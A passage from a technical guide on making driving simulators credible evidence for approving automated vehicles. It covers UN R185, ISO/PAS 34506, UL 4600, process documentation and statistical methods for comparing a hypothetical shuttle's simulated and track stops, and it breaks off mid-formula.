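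The numerical error can be over 40% of the developer's 0.4-metre margin, however realistic the simulation looks. If the simulated shuttle can react only at an update, it may react up to 0.17 metres of travel too early or too late, depending on how the software rounds.

The draft also covered the qualifications of the individual staff who run the toolchain. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and suppliers in the United States, objected that assessors should judge the simulator's output, not employees' credentials. The objection has some merit, because a well-qualified team can still build a poor brake model. But the output alone doesn't show whether someone chose the forty track runs because their results matched the simulation, and an experienced team is less likely to make that mistake.

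Manufacturers also have to keep validation data. At a meeting in May 2026, experts noticed that the drafts lacked an industry proposal they had already agreed on, and they revised both texts. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* says the proposal clarifies how manufacturers retain data from simulation validation. If a shuttle hits somebody two years after approval, investigators will need the original matched pairs to check whether the camera model was ever accurate for half-hidden pedestrians.

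### What the assessor checks

R185, as quoted by Foretellix, requires the assessor to verify that the "combined coverage" of virtual, track and real-world tests is enough to support the claims in the safety case (paragraph 8.3.2.1.2). Coverage here means how fully the scenarios represent the situations that matter for the requirement. The manufacturer must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind its claim of reasonable coverage (paragraph 7.3.2.16(a)).

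The shuttle's developer doesn't need a simulator that handles every condition, because the assessor judges coverage across all three pillars. If the toolchain's scope excludes wet streets, track tests on a wetted surface can fill the gap. Real-world testing is one of the three pillars in the paragraph Foretellix quotes, so Foretellix overstates the point when it concludes that miles driven are not evidence under R185. Miles are weak evidence without a record of the conditions, but a log of 10,000 miles on the shuttle's own streets, with every parked van marked, would help show that the scenarios are realistic.

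Assessors may also run their own confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal to explain paragraph 8.3.3.1, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, would allow these tests to be virtual as long as they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. This saves time, but if the assessor uses the manufacturer's toolchain, its errors will also affect the assessor's results. To check the camera model, the assessor would have to run some scenarios on a test track.

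The UN has also drafted a guidance and interpretation document that explains the provisions with examples. It covers simulation credibility and creates no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would address much of the industry's complaint about staff, because manufacturers could demonstrate competence through training, supervision, defined responsibilities and records of experience, with no prescribed qualifications. The forum received a version of the guidance in November 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 as a possible adoption date. R185 will therefore probably take effect about two months before its official guidance does.

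### ISO/PAS 34506 and the qualification of whole simulators

A manufacturer who has to show that a toolchain is credible still needs a method for doing so. ISO published one, ISO/PAS 34506, on 7 October 2026. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. The stated scope of ISO/PAS 34506 is a qualification scheme for "virtual test environments", with criteria and procedures for assessing them in open loop and closed loop (ISO, 2026).

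Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes qualification at three levels: the simulator's performance, how a company developed it, and how people use it. A simulator can fail at any of these levels. The shuttle's toolchain might match the track closely (performance) but have no record of who changed the brake model (process). Or it might do well on both while an engineer uses it to simulate driving at 50 km/h, far outside its validated range (usage).

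Both open-loop and closed-loop tests are needed because they fail in different ways. For example, a simulated camera might detect pedestrians at the right distance in every frame of an open-loop test. When the shuttle brakes in closed loop, its nose should dip, pointing the camera slightly downwards. If the vehicle model omits the dip, the later images are wrong even though every open-loop comparison looked fine.

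The specification does not apply to individual simulation models, such as sensor or vehicle-dynamics models, or to the performance of the driving system itself. Assessing the whole environment can reveal the combined errors that worried Barbedienne and colleagues, but the environment can also give a correct result because its errors cancel out. Suppose the simulated camera reacts 0.05 seconds too late and the simulated brakes are 0.3 metres per second squared too strong. At 30 km/h the two errors nearly cancel and the simulated clearance is right to within 3 centimetres, so comparing whole stops at that speed would not reveal either fault. At 40 km/h the same errors make the simulated clearance about 14 centimetres too large.

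Because of the exclusion, if a developer replaces the lidar model with a new one, somebody has to validate the new model separately, since the earlier qualification of the whole environment cannot show that it is sound. A qualified environment is also not evidence that the shuttle is safe. Highways News notes that the specification can support an application under R185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

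### UL 4600 and the topics a safety case has to cover

UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, treats simulation as part of the safety case. It is a voluntary standard for evaluating autonomous products, mainly road vehicles, first published in 2020 and in its third edition since 2023. It lists topics that the safety case has to address, and the developer supplies the claims, arguments and evidence for each one. It does not prescribe a test that the vehicle has to pass or a number of miles to drive.

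The topics are written as prompts, in four grades. A developer must address every mandatory prompt, and every required one unless it cannot apply to the product. The developer can omit a highly recommended prompt if it records a reason, and recommended prompts are optional. The standard also lists pitfalls, which are mistakes its contributors considered likely. A team can use these lists as a source of defeaters.

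Simulation does not have a single place in this structure. It comes up under testing and validation, where the developer argues that the results are valid, and under tool qualification, where the developer argues that a fault in a tool will not cause or conceal a hazard. It also comes up under data, because engineers build and tune simulators with recordings. For the shuttle, the three topics lead to quite different questions:

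- Testing: do the simulated stops match physical ones closely enough for the claimed clearance?
- Tool qualification: could a bug in the pass/fail check record a collision as a pass?
- Data: do the recordings that engineers used to tune the camera model include people in dark clothes?

A developer who only compared simulated stops with track stops would answer the testing question and could easily miss the other two.

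The weakness of this approach is that a developer can address a prompt badly, for example by arguing that the camera model is valid because its images look convincing. UL 4600 relies on an assessor independent of the developers to catch this, so its value depends heavily on how well the assessor understands simulation.

### The documents compared

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What is judged | Accuracy threshold for the simulator | Who judges |
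|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN R185 | Adopted by vote; in force from about 30 January 2027 unless enough members object | The safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and the credibility of its test environments | None; the manufacturer justifies its own | Approval authority or technical service |
| GTR 26 | In the global registry; binding only through national law | The same matters as R185 | None; the manufacturer justifies its own | Depends on national law |
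| EU 2022/1426 | Binding | The automated vehicle, including the credibility of virtual toolchains | None; the criteria are qualitative | Approval authority or technical service |
| ISO/PAS 34506 | Voluntary | The whole virtual test environment, in open and closed loop | The scheme has its own qualification criteria | Whoever applies the scheme: manufacturers, technical services or authorities |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Whether the safety case covers the listed topics adequately | None; the developer argues for one | The developer's own auditors and an independent assessor |

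### Whether the rules should set thresholds

The UN texts deliberately leave thresholds to the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), Japan's delegate, a co-chair of the group that drafted them, explained that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. London adds a technical reason, that a single accuracy figure for a product would mean little because accuracy depends on how engineers configure and render the simulation. The draft GTR therefore links quality to risk and sets no level of fidelity.

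The shuttle's tolerance of 0.4 metres applies only at 30 km/h. If it passes the parked vans at 20 km/h, it needs only 5.9 metres to stop, and the tolerance grows to 5.6 metres. A legal limit of one metre would therefore be far too lax at 30 km/h and needlessly strict at 20 km/h. The AAMVA (2026), the association of motor vehicle administrators in North America, also favours performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

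The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the draft has no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer cannot know when to stop testing. It also fears that authorities in different countries will judge the same simulator differently. Car makers are asking for firmer targets for the result and more freedom in how they meet them.

Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, warned in its comments to NHTSA that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" if manufacturers judge themselves without independent evaluation. This risk is greater when no threshold is set for acceptable simulator error. If the matched pairs showed errors of up to 0.6 metres and the shuttle's developer then declared 0.7 metres acceptable, every document would be in order, but the toolchain would still be too inaccurate to support the claim.

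A lenient approval in one country can also take effect in others, because members of the 1958 treaty recognise one another's approvals. R185 sets requirements for the competence of approval authorities, but the British delegate explained that they apply only to the authority granting an approval, not to those receiving it. The Alliance, which has an interest in lighter review, doubts that any jurisdiction yet has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth that the draft GTR expects. If it is right, assessors are least able to challenge a manufacturer's threshold when the simulation is most complex.

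Regulators could require manufacturers to derive each tolerance from the claim it supports and to record it before comparing the simulator with the track. This would be more useful than a universal figure, which seems the wrong remedy. An assessor could check the shuttle's 0.4 metres with simple arithmetic, and a tolerance of 0.7 metres would fail. Regulators could then concentrate on the harder question of whether the matched pairs are representative.

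The same dispute has started over other vehicle rules. A UN workshop in May 2026 discussed wider use of virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones, and most participants wanted to reuse the text on automated driving. They still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). A draft rail standard, summarized in iTeh Standards' *Railway applications*, bases the required credibility level on the possible consequences and the system's complexity.

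### How far the texts cover learned simulators

The duty to document each toolchain applies equally to a camera model that programmers wrote and to one that a neural network learned from recordings, but it is harder to fulfill for the learned model. Engineers can list the assumptions of a conventional brake model because a programmer wrote them into it. The assumptions of a network that learned to render the shuttle's street aren't written down anywhere, so the team has to discover its limitations by testing. Release records also become more important, since retraining on new recordings can change how every pedestrian looks without any change to the code.

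ISO/PAS 34506 sets criteria for the environment as a whole, so in principle it could apply to a learned simulator without anyone inspecting the network. But Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British developer of automated driving that contributed to the specification, told Highways News that he hoped it would develop further "to cover the latest advances in simulation methods". That suggests its current criteria fit conventional simulators better. UL 4600's topics on tools and data also cover learned simulators, although the developer has to work out what would make a convincing argument.

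The UN has begun a second phase of work on its rules. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a European Commission paper from October on gaps in the provisions for credibility and testing. It also lists a Japanese proposal on end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. Japan's concerns include hidden decision-making and results that are hard to reproduce. These concerns apply equally to a simulator built from a neural network, but the proposal covers only the driving system.

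## Running and documenting a credible simulation process

An assessor may ask the shuttle's developer which version of the camera model produced a result, who approved that version and what it leaves out. The developer can answer only if someone recorded this information during the work. UN R185 will require such records, so companies need a routine for producing them.

The Credible Simulation Process is one published routine. The idea came from SmartSE, a project group of prostep ivip, an association of manufacturers, software vendors and researchers. SET Level, a German research project with 20 partners including BMW, Volkswagen and Bosch, worked it out in detail between 2019 and 2022. *Gemeinsamer Schlussbericht für das Projekt SET Level* (Rude, Köster and colleagues, 2023), the project's final report, describes four layers. The top layer is product development, which involves many decisions.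 The second is a single decision that relies on simulation. That decision triggers the third layer, a simulation, which triggers the fourth, model building.

### From the engineering question to the decision

The work in each of the lower layers follows the same phases. For the shuttle's simulation, the records might look like this:

| Phase | What engineers do | What the shuttle's developer records |
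|---|---|---|
| Analysis | State the question and why simulation can help answer it | Does Release 4.2 stop at least 0.5 metres short of the pedestrian's path on a dry street in daylight? |
| Requirements | Set what the models and data must achieve | Clearance overstated by at most 0.4 metres; camera model includes half-hidden people |
| Design | Choose models, parameters, test cases and software | Camera model 8, brake model 3, the list of scenarios, an update every 0.02 seconds |
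| Implementation | Build or obtain the models, connect them and verify the result | Model files, settings and checks against stops worked out by hand |
| Execution | Run the simulation | Logs, software versions, random seeds and any runs that crashed |
| Evaluation | Analyse the results and check their quality | Smallest clearance 0.9 metres; twelve runs excluded, with reasons |
| Fulfilment | Decide whether the simulation met its requirements | Accepted for dry streets in daylight, not for dusk |

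The table lists the phases in logical order, but real projects move back and forth between them. For example, if the evaluation shows that the update interval is too coarse, the engineers return to the design phase.

A simulation request links the decision to the simulation and contains the question, the requirements and the purpose. prostep ivip's *Guard Rails for Simulation Credibility Standards and Recommendation* (2024) assigns the two sides to different roles. A decision maker defines the question, the criteria and the harm a wrong answer could do. A simulation engineer builds and runs the simulation and reports how credible it is. The decision maker then weighs the result alongside track tests, calculations and expert judgement. In a small company one person may play both roles, which makes it easier to soften a requirement after a disappointing result.

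The requirements phase needs both the simulation engineer and the person responsible for the braking decision. In an example from Rude and colleagues, a company is developing a camera-based function that must recognise dangerous occlusions at pedestrian crossings. It requires the camera model to get the field of view right and the simulation to run at least ten times faster than real time. At that speed, one computer could simulate a million ten-second encounters in about 12 days. But a camera model that gets only the field of view right could not show how late the shuttle's detector notices a half-hidden person. The person responsible for the braking decision should therefore reject this simplification, even though a simulation engineer might accept it.

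The final report also has to be usable. prostep ivip's *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025) describes a company that simulated an overload on a steering system but still ran the physical test, because the simulation report did not state whether the design met its requirements. The association wants simulations to end in a verdict as clear as that of a physical test. For the shuttle, the report should state the margin along with the verdict, because a bare "pass" would hide that the toolchain's error could use up all the spare clearance.

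### Building and tracing each model

Each model has its own smaller version of the process, the Credible Modeling Process, which starts with a modelling request and ends with a modelling report. This matters most when another company builds the model. Suppose the shuttle's developer orders a camera model from the camera's manufacturer before the physical camera exists. The request might cover pedestrians visible from the waist up at 8 to 20 metres and require a detection time accurate to 0.03 seconds. The manufacturer would return the model with its test results, the data behind them and the model's limits, such as "not compared with recordings below 1,000 lux".

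In SET Level, a request has the same structure as the process record, with only some of the fields filled in. The supplier's software can therefore import the entries without anyone retyping them. The customer can also send an empty "shell" of the model with its inputs and outputs already fixed, which prevents some misunderstandings about how the model connects.

The project used two related file formats, one for describing a whole simulation task and one for describing a single resource such as a model, tool, map or scenario. The Modelica Association's *SSP Layered Standard Traceability* now provides formats for exchanging this information between companies. A specification from SystemX and prostep ivip follows the same phases and classifies each item by how obligatory it is.

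Recording the links between files is as important as recording their contents. *Schlussbericht SET Level* (2023), by the software company PROSTEP AG (a project partner, separate from the association), describes a problem with the project's first archive. Each simulation's record pointed to the street map it used, but nobody looking at a map could see which simulations depended on it. PROSTEP's tracing software added links that users can follow in both directions. With such links, an assessor of the shuttle could trace the 0.9 metres back through the run log and camera model to the original track recordings. If somebody later found that the test track's clock was wrong, the developer could trace forward to every result that relied on those recordings.

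PROSTEP AG also helped turn the process into a checklist because the original was too general for daily use. It organised workshops in which five pairs of car makers and suppliers tried out how two companies cooperate under the process. Such workshops can show whether companies are able to follow it, but they are not evidence that the resulting simulations predict track tests any better.

### Scaling the effort to the risk

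Not every simulation needs documentation this thorough. ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for computational models of medical devices, scales the effort to how much the model influences the decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The 2024 paper from prostep ivip presents a similar method from Bosch. The method's consequence scale, adapted from an earlier edition of NASA's simulation standard, runs from negligible to catastrophic. For safety, this ranges from no injury to permanent disability or death. Cost, schedule and technical performance have parallel scales. Influence runs from negligible, where physical tests will supply other data, to controlling, where no other data exist.

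The same toolchain can therefore need very different amounts of evidence. A wrong choice would waste perhaps a week if the shuttle's developer is using the toolchain to choose which of two camera mounts to try first on the track, but it could kill someone if the toolchain supports the release of the braking software. A developer can understate influence more easily than consequence, for example by calling a million simulated encounters "supporting evidence" for forty track tests.

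Once the risk is clear, the developer can use the current NASA standard, NASA-STD-7009B, to decide what to examine. According to Barbedienne and colleagues, it covers data traceability, verification, validation, technical review, and product and process management. For the shuttle, data traceability would include recording where the brake measurements came from, and technical review would include having someone outside the modelling team challenge the camera model. The requirements apply throughout a model's life, so engineers have to review them after every modification. Barbedienne and colleagues consider the standard best suited to simulations whose errors could do serious harm.

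The 2025 paper from prostep ivip offers a simpler scale of four credibility levels, based on what the simulation is for.

| Level | Purpose | Use for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trend behaviour | Compare early design ideas | Does a higher camera see over more parked cars? |
| 2. Quantitative predictions | Choose a design and prepare physical tests | At which distances should the track tests start? |
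| 3. Design evaluation | Reduce the number of physical tests, with statistical proof for the main working range | Track tests cover some distances and speeds, simulation the rest |
| 4. Virtual verification and validation | Replace physical tests, over the full working range and with the main uncertainties analysed | No further track tests for this requirement |

Each level sets minimum requirements for process maturity, verification, and validation with uncertainty quantification. Each company sets its own requirements for a fourth factor, staff qualifications.

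Readers can tell little about the danger from the level alone. In one of the paper's examples, engineers simulate the strength of a steering rod and of a windscreen-wiper arm. Both simulations need level 3 because both serve to evaluate a design. But a broken steering rod can kill, so its test plan and load data must be far more extensive. Anyone who sees "level 3" on a supplier's report therefore also needs to know what risk the supplier had in mind.

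Other industries are drafting similar schemes. The draft rail standard that iTeh Standards summarizes considers both the system's complexity and the possible consequences. This would tend to require more evidence for the shuttle because its toolchain joins so many models, even if track tests supplied most of the information. A draft aerospace standard, *Verification and validation of numerical models and simulations*, considers criticality, complexity, the maturity of the model and the skills of the staff.

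### Scoring the shuttle's toolchain

Suppose the developer wants level 3 for the stop on a dry street, so that simulation can replace most of the track tests. The paper sets no figure for "statistical proof", so the developer decides in advance to show, with 95% confidence, that the toolchain overstates clearance by more than 0.4 metres in fewer than 5% of runs. The evidence below is invented.

| Factor | Evidence | Level reached |
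|---|---|---|
| Process maturity | A test plan written before the track runs, but nobody can reproduce results older than three months | 3 |
| Verification | Simulated stops match hand calculations; halving the update interval changes clearance by at most 0.08 metres | 3 |
| Validation and uncertainty | Forty matched pairs, none overstating clearance by more than 0.4 metres, all with a dummy in light clothing | 2 |

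The toolchain reaches only level 2, because a level requires every factor to meet its minimum. By the rule of three, forty runs without an excessive error are consistent with an excessive-error rate of up to 7.5%. The developer would need about sixty such runs, drawn from the whole working range, including people in dark clothes. Until then, the simulation can help plan the track tests but cannot replace them.

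Bosch uses a finer scale, according to the same paper. Its engineers consider 15 activities, such as checking numerical errors or the quality of the reference data, and grade the relevant ones from a (nothing done) to d. Bosch has no overall grade yet but plans to introduce the four levels. Keeping both seems wise, because a manager can use the overall level, while an engineer could see from the detailed grades that the shuttle's problem is the test dummy's clothing.

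The car supplier ZF warns that replacing a physical test with a simulation can also leave failures undetected, because a physical test often covers several ways of failing and a simulation usually predicts only one. For example, a simulation of clearance doesn't show whether the brakes overheat or a standing passenger falls over, but stopping the vehicle on a test track does. ZF's engineers therefore list everything the physical test would have caught before they drop it.

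### Credible models in an unreliable assembly

A toolchain can fail even when every model in it has a good score, because small errors can add up across the models. Barbedienne and colleagues argue that connected models can also behave in ways they don't separately, and that no existing framework has a systematic method for dealing with this. Their example is a generic architecture in which each model has its own credibility and passes variables to its neighbours.

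For the shuttle, the fault could lie between two models. Suppose a real image takes 0.04 seconds to travel from the camera to the computer. The camera supplier's model ends where the image leaves the camera, and the computer supplier's model begins where the image arrives. Both models are accurate and pass their own tests, but neither includes the delay. At 30 km/h, the assembled simulation therefore overstates clearance by 0.33 metres, which is most of the allowance.

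The software that connects models can also introduce errors. Rude and colleagues point out that a coupled simulation can become numerically unstable even if each simulator is stable by itself. To isolate the effect of the coupling, engineers would have to compare the result with that of a single program that simulates everything together, and usually no such program exists.

Barbedienne and colleagues suggest asking how strongly each model's errors affect the final decision, instead of adding up credibility scores. The usual tools help only partly, because they measure the influence of single parameters and don't directly measure the influence of a whole model, such as the camera model. They can also require many simulation runs. With 20 parameters, the Morris method, which changes one parameter at a time from several random starting points, needs 210 runs for ten starting points. Sobol indices,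 which divide the variation in the result among the parameters and their combinations, could need 22,000 runs with a sample size of 1,000.

Their preferred method, which they present only as a proposal, comes from research on neural networks, where scientists remove some neurons and see how the output changes. Removing the camera model from the shuttle's toolchain would leave the braking software without input, but an engineer could replace it with a crude rule, such as "every pedestrian is detected 0.5 seconds after becoming visible". If the smallest clearance hardly changes, the camera model's finer details matter little for this claim. If it changes by 0.3 metres, the camera model is where the validation budget should go. The method would not reveal the missing 0.04 seconds, which only a test of the complete chain can expose.

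### Changes that reopen the argument

After each change to the toolchain, the shuttle or the conditions of use, the developer has to decide which evidence to collect again.

| Change | Evidence in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the camera model | Matched pairs that used the old version | Comparisons of first detection, then some complete stops |
| A retrained pedestrian detector | Reaction times, since simulated images may suit the new detector better than real ones do | Matched pairs and simulated encounters |
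| Different brake pads | The brake model | Track stops, empty and fully loaded |
| A new street where the shuttle drives at 40 km/h | The tolerance, the scenarios and the validation domain | Nearly everything; the shuttle now needs almost 18 metres to stop |
| A new colour for the passenger display | None | Only a note explaining why |

Changes to the meaning of data are especially easy to miss. PROSTEP AG distinguishes them from changes of form, such as an extra parameter, which software can detect. Suppose a supplier redefines "distance to pedestrian" so that it is measured to the centre of the pedestrian's body instead of the nearest edge. The value is still a number in metres, so every program accepts it, but it is now perhaps 0.25 metres too large. SET Level created change control boards to agree on such changes and plan when everyone would adopt them.

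Small changes also add up. Ten updates that each increase the simulated clearance by 0.04 metres would use up the shuttle's whole allowance, even though each looks harmless compared with the previous version. The developer should therefore compare every new version with the last version that engineers checked on the track.

Operating conditions can change even when the software doesn't. prostep ivip recommends a feedback loop during a product's use to check whether the simulation's assumptions still hold. For example, if a shuttle becomes popular and often runs full, a brake model based on half-empty shuttles may no longer be adequate.

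### Replaying events from service

Events on the road, even harmless ones, can test the predictions the developer made before release. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 14 metres ahead of a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h, and the shuttle stops 2.3 metres short of her path. The developer reconstructs the event from the log and runs it with the same driving software in the toolchain that supported the release. The simulated shuttle stops 2.9 metres short. The toolchain has overstated clearance by 0.6 metres, which contradicts the safety case's claim that this error is at most 0.4 metres.

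The log can also help locate the fault. If the real shuttle began to brake 0.57 seconds after the pedestrian became visible, and the simulated one after 0.50, that 0.07-second difference accounts for almost all of the error. The simulated brakes are probably accurate, and the camera model probably detects pedestrians too quickly.

Engineers should replay an event with the original toolchain before they correct anything, since a replay with an improved camera model would no longer test the earlier prediction. They also need data from ordinary stops, not just alarming ones. If a shuttle saves data only when it brakes hard, the archive will miss cases where it failed to notice a pedestrian who jumped back in time.

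### Whether a good process can certify a wrong model

A team can complete every phase and every record and still simulate a camera that detects pedestrians earlier than the real one would. Barbedienne and colleagues object that credibility frameworks rely mainly on what modellers report about their own work and give others few ways to check it. The problem is worse when a supplier delivers a compiled model to protect its know-how, because the customer cannot inspect the contents.

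In an example from prostep ivip's 2025 paper, engineers use a simple simulation to choose a motor for a car window. A wrong choice would waste about €20,000 and three weeks, so the simulation needs level 2, and the paper considers the requirements met because this type of simulation is well established. That is reasonable for a window motor, but it would be dangerous to release the shuttle on the argument that we have always used the same camera model.

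Defenders of process evidence reply that it was never meant to replace validation. In prostep ivip's scheme, validation is a separate factor, and perfect records cannot compensate for a poor match with physical data. prostep ivip also argues that a model does not have to be highly realistic as long as its error is known, and determining and recording that error takes an orderly process. At ZF, a board of test, simulation and product experts checks each engineer's assessment before others may use the model. intacs, a process-assessment organisation, lists Modeling & Simulation SPICE, an assessment model for simulation work that could give customers a common way to judge a supplier's process.

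A track comparison is of little use if nobody knows which version of the toolchain it tested. But a company's own board may share its engineers' blind spots, and an outside assessor who examines only the process will not find out when the camera detects a pedestrian. A modest physical check would help. After the developer has locked the simulated results, the assessor could pick ten scenarios at random and have the shuttle drive them on a track. Ten runs would miss the problem only about once in a thousand times if the toolchain were wrong in half of all scenarios, but 60% of the time if it were wrong in one out of twenty.

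## Comparing the simulator with physical tests

To find out how far the toolchain overstates clearance, the shuttle's developer has to drive the real shuttle towards a dummy, measure where it stops and compare the result with the simulation. *Simulation Verification & Validation*, a University of Warwick report by Zhang, distinguishes this validation from testing the system itself. If the shuttle hits the dummy both on the track and in simulation, it has failed its test, but the toolchain has correctly predicted the failure.

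### The procedure

Validating a whole toolchain takes six steps:

1. Choose the quantity that decides the verdict. For the shuttle this is clearance.
2. Choose test points across the validation domain, such as four speeds, three distances to the dummy, and an empty and a full shuttle.
3. Drive each test point several times.
4. Simulate every run again from its measured inputs.
5. Compare the simulated and physical results.
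6. Subtract an allowance for the error from every later simulated clearance before deciding whether it is a pass.

Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Model Validation and Scenario Selection for Virtual-Based Homologation of Automated Vehicles*, followed such a procedure with a car that steers itself within its lane. The verdict depended on whether the car touched a lane marking in a bend, so they measured the smallest distance between the car's edge and the line. They divided the driving conditions into a grid whose cells each spanned 10 km/h in speed and 0.25 m/s² in sideways acceleration. They then searched maps of two German roads for bends that would fill the cells and found 17 test points. They preferred a planned grid to randomly recorded driving because a driver can repeat a test at the same bend and speed. They aimed for at least three runs per point, and ten to fifteen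 at some. They lost several runs because the speed drifted, but kept at least two for every point.

The fourth step is necessary because test drives never follow the plan exactly. If the shuttle approaches the dummy at 31 km/h instead of the planned 30, it needs 0.6 metres more to stop. An engineer who simulates the plan would wrongly attribute that difference to the toolchain, whose whole error allowance is 0.4 metres. Stadler, Montanari and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *A Credibility Assessment Approach for Scenario-Based Virtual Testing of Automated Driving Functions* by building each simulated scenario from the recording of a real drive, so that the virtual car meets the same surroundings as the real one. They score how similarly the two cars behave, using some measures based on one signal and others that combine several, and they tried the method on an example test bench. The scores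 are mainly relative, so they can show which of two toolchains comes closer to reality, but the shuttle's developer also needs to know whether the better one is close enough.

### Keeping calibration and validation apart

Calibration means adjusting a model until it matches measurements. Engineers then need different test runs to validate the model, because it has already been adjusted to match the ones used for calibration.

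*Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how engineers validated an in-house simulator using representative scenarios on a test track. They fine-tuned the scenario parameters with data from the vehicle tests to align the simulation with the physical runs. This is a legitimate use of measured inputs for a parameter such as the vehicle's speed, which describes what happened in the test. But if engineers also tuned a property of the model, such as the range of a simulated sensor, that would be calibration, and some of the agreement with those same runs would be inevitable.

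Setting aside half the runs for validation helps little if they all come from the same test point. Ten stops at 30 km/h are so similar that a model tuned on five of them will probably fit the other five. Tuning at 20 and 30 km/h and validating at 25 and 35 km/h is more informative.

### Measures of agreement

Trajectory error compares two paths moment by moment. If *sᵢ* and *rᵢ* are the simulated and real positions at moment *i*, and there are *N* moments, the root-mean-square error is

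RMSE = √[(1/*N*) Σ(*sᵢ* − *rᵢ*)²].

The RMSE can understate a brief error in a long recording. Suppose the simulated shuttle matches the real one perfectly for 18 seconds, then is half a metre out of place for the last two. The RMSE over the full 20 seconds is 0.16 metres, although the clearance at the end is wrong by 0.5 metres.

Time to collision (TTC) is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the vehicle is closing on it. It grows without limit as the shuttle comes to rest, so engineers compare the smallest value in each run:

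TTC error = min TTC (simulated) − min TTC (real).

For a shuttle that brakes steadily at *a* and stops with clearance *c*, the minimum time to collision (TTC) is √(2*c*/*a*). If *a* is 5 metres per second squared, a simulated clearance of 2.4 metres gives a minimum TTC of 0.98 seconds, and a real clearance of 1.9 metres gives 0.87 seconds. TTC is more useful in encounters where nobody stops, such as when a pedestrian hurries across just ahead of the shuttle.

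Correlation measures whether two sets of values rise and fall together. With *s̄* and *r̄* as the averages, it is

*ρ* = Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*rᵢ* − *r̄*) / √[Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)² Σ(*rᵢ* − *r̄*)²].

A simulator that overstates every clearance by half a metre still has a correlation of 1 with the physical tests. A high correlation may be enough to rank two designs, but it doesn't support a claim that the system stops half a metre short of an obstacle.

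The area metric takes account of how results scatter. A cumulative distribution function *F*(*y*) gives the share of runs with a clearance of *y* or less. The metric is the area between the simulated and real curves, in metres, and it has two parts:

*E*over = ∫ max(*F*real − *F*sim, 0) d*y*

*E*under = ∫ max(*F*sim − *F*real, 0) d*y*.

The area between the cumulative distributions of simulated and measured clearance has two parts. One measures how much the simulator overstates clearance, which can cause false confidence, and the other measures how much it understates it. Suppose three track stops leave 1.6, 1.9 and 2.2 metres, and three simulated stops leave 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0 metres. The averages are identical, but the simulator overstates the smallest clearance by 0.2 metres and understates the largest by the same amount. Dividing each difference by the number of stops makes each part of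 the area about 0.07 metres. Riedmaier and colleagues chose this metric because averaging the runs first would hide these differences.

Finally, engineers can count how often the verdicts agree. Here are invented results for 100 matched pairs:

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 90 | 3 (false confidence) |
| Fails in simulation | 2 (false alarms) | 5 |

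The verdicts agree in 95% of pairs, but the simulator missed three of the eight real failures. Developers can make the agreement rate as high as they like by adding easy scenarios. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for reporting the full table of verdicts, with routine scenarios kept separate from those near the pass/fail limit.

### Random variation and missing knowledge

Two stops in the same conditions never match exactly, because tyre grip, brake temperature and the moment of first detection vary from run to run. Engineers call this aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. For example, a fully loaded shuttle might decelerate at the same rate in every stop, but nobody has measured that rate yet. More knowledge can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, as Reisgys and colleagues note, although statistics can describe aleatory uncertainty.

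Treating an unknown constant as if it varied at random can produce a misleadingly precise answer. Suppose the pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead of the shuttle at 30 km/h. The reaction time varies at random around 0.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The deceleration is constant, but engineers know only that it lies between 4.8 and 5.2 metres per second squared. If it is 4.8, about 35% of stops leave less than the required half metre. If it is 5.2, only 0.4% do. An engineer who has the simulator draw a new deceleration for every run will report roughly 10%, which is wrong for either of these decelerations.

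A probability box separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers fix the deceleration at one value, run the simulator many times with random reaction times and plot the cumulative distribution of clearance. They then repeat this for other decelerations in the range. The outermost curves form the box, and the true curve lies between them if the range is right and the model is accurate. In this example, the box puts the share of stops with too little clearance between 0.4% and 35%. That range is wide because the deceleration is uncertain, so the developer should measure the brakes before running more simulations.

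No model is perfectly accurate, so the box also has to grow by the error that the physical comparison revealed. *Statistical Validation Framework for Automotive Vehicle Simulations Using Uncertainty Learning* uses probability boxes together with the area metric. In the lane-keeping study, Riedmaier and colleagues apply what amounts to the simplest possible box. They take a single simulated distance *y* and widen it to

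[*y* − *u*over, *y* + *u*under],

where the two *u* terms are upper bounds on the overstatement and understatement predicted for that scenario. The car passes only if the lower end of the interval is above the limit.

### Ten stops on a track

Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 30 km/h when a dummy appears 13.5 metres ahead. In every run, the simulator predicts that the shuttle will stop 2.4 metres short of the dummy. In ten track tests, the shuttle stops an average of 1.9 metres short, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The simulator therefore overstates the average clearance by 0.5 metres, a larger error than the developer hoped for.

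Subtracting 0.5 metres from later results would correct only the average, and about half of all real stops would still be shorter than the corrected figure. A one-sided 95% prediction bound adds an allowance for the next individual stop:

*b* = (2.4 − 1.9) + *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*).

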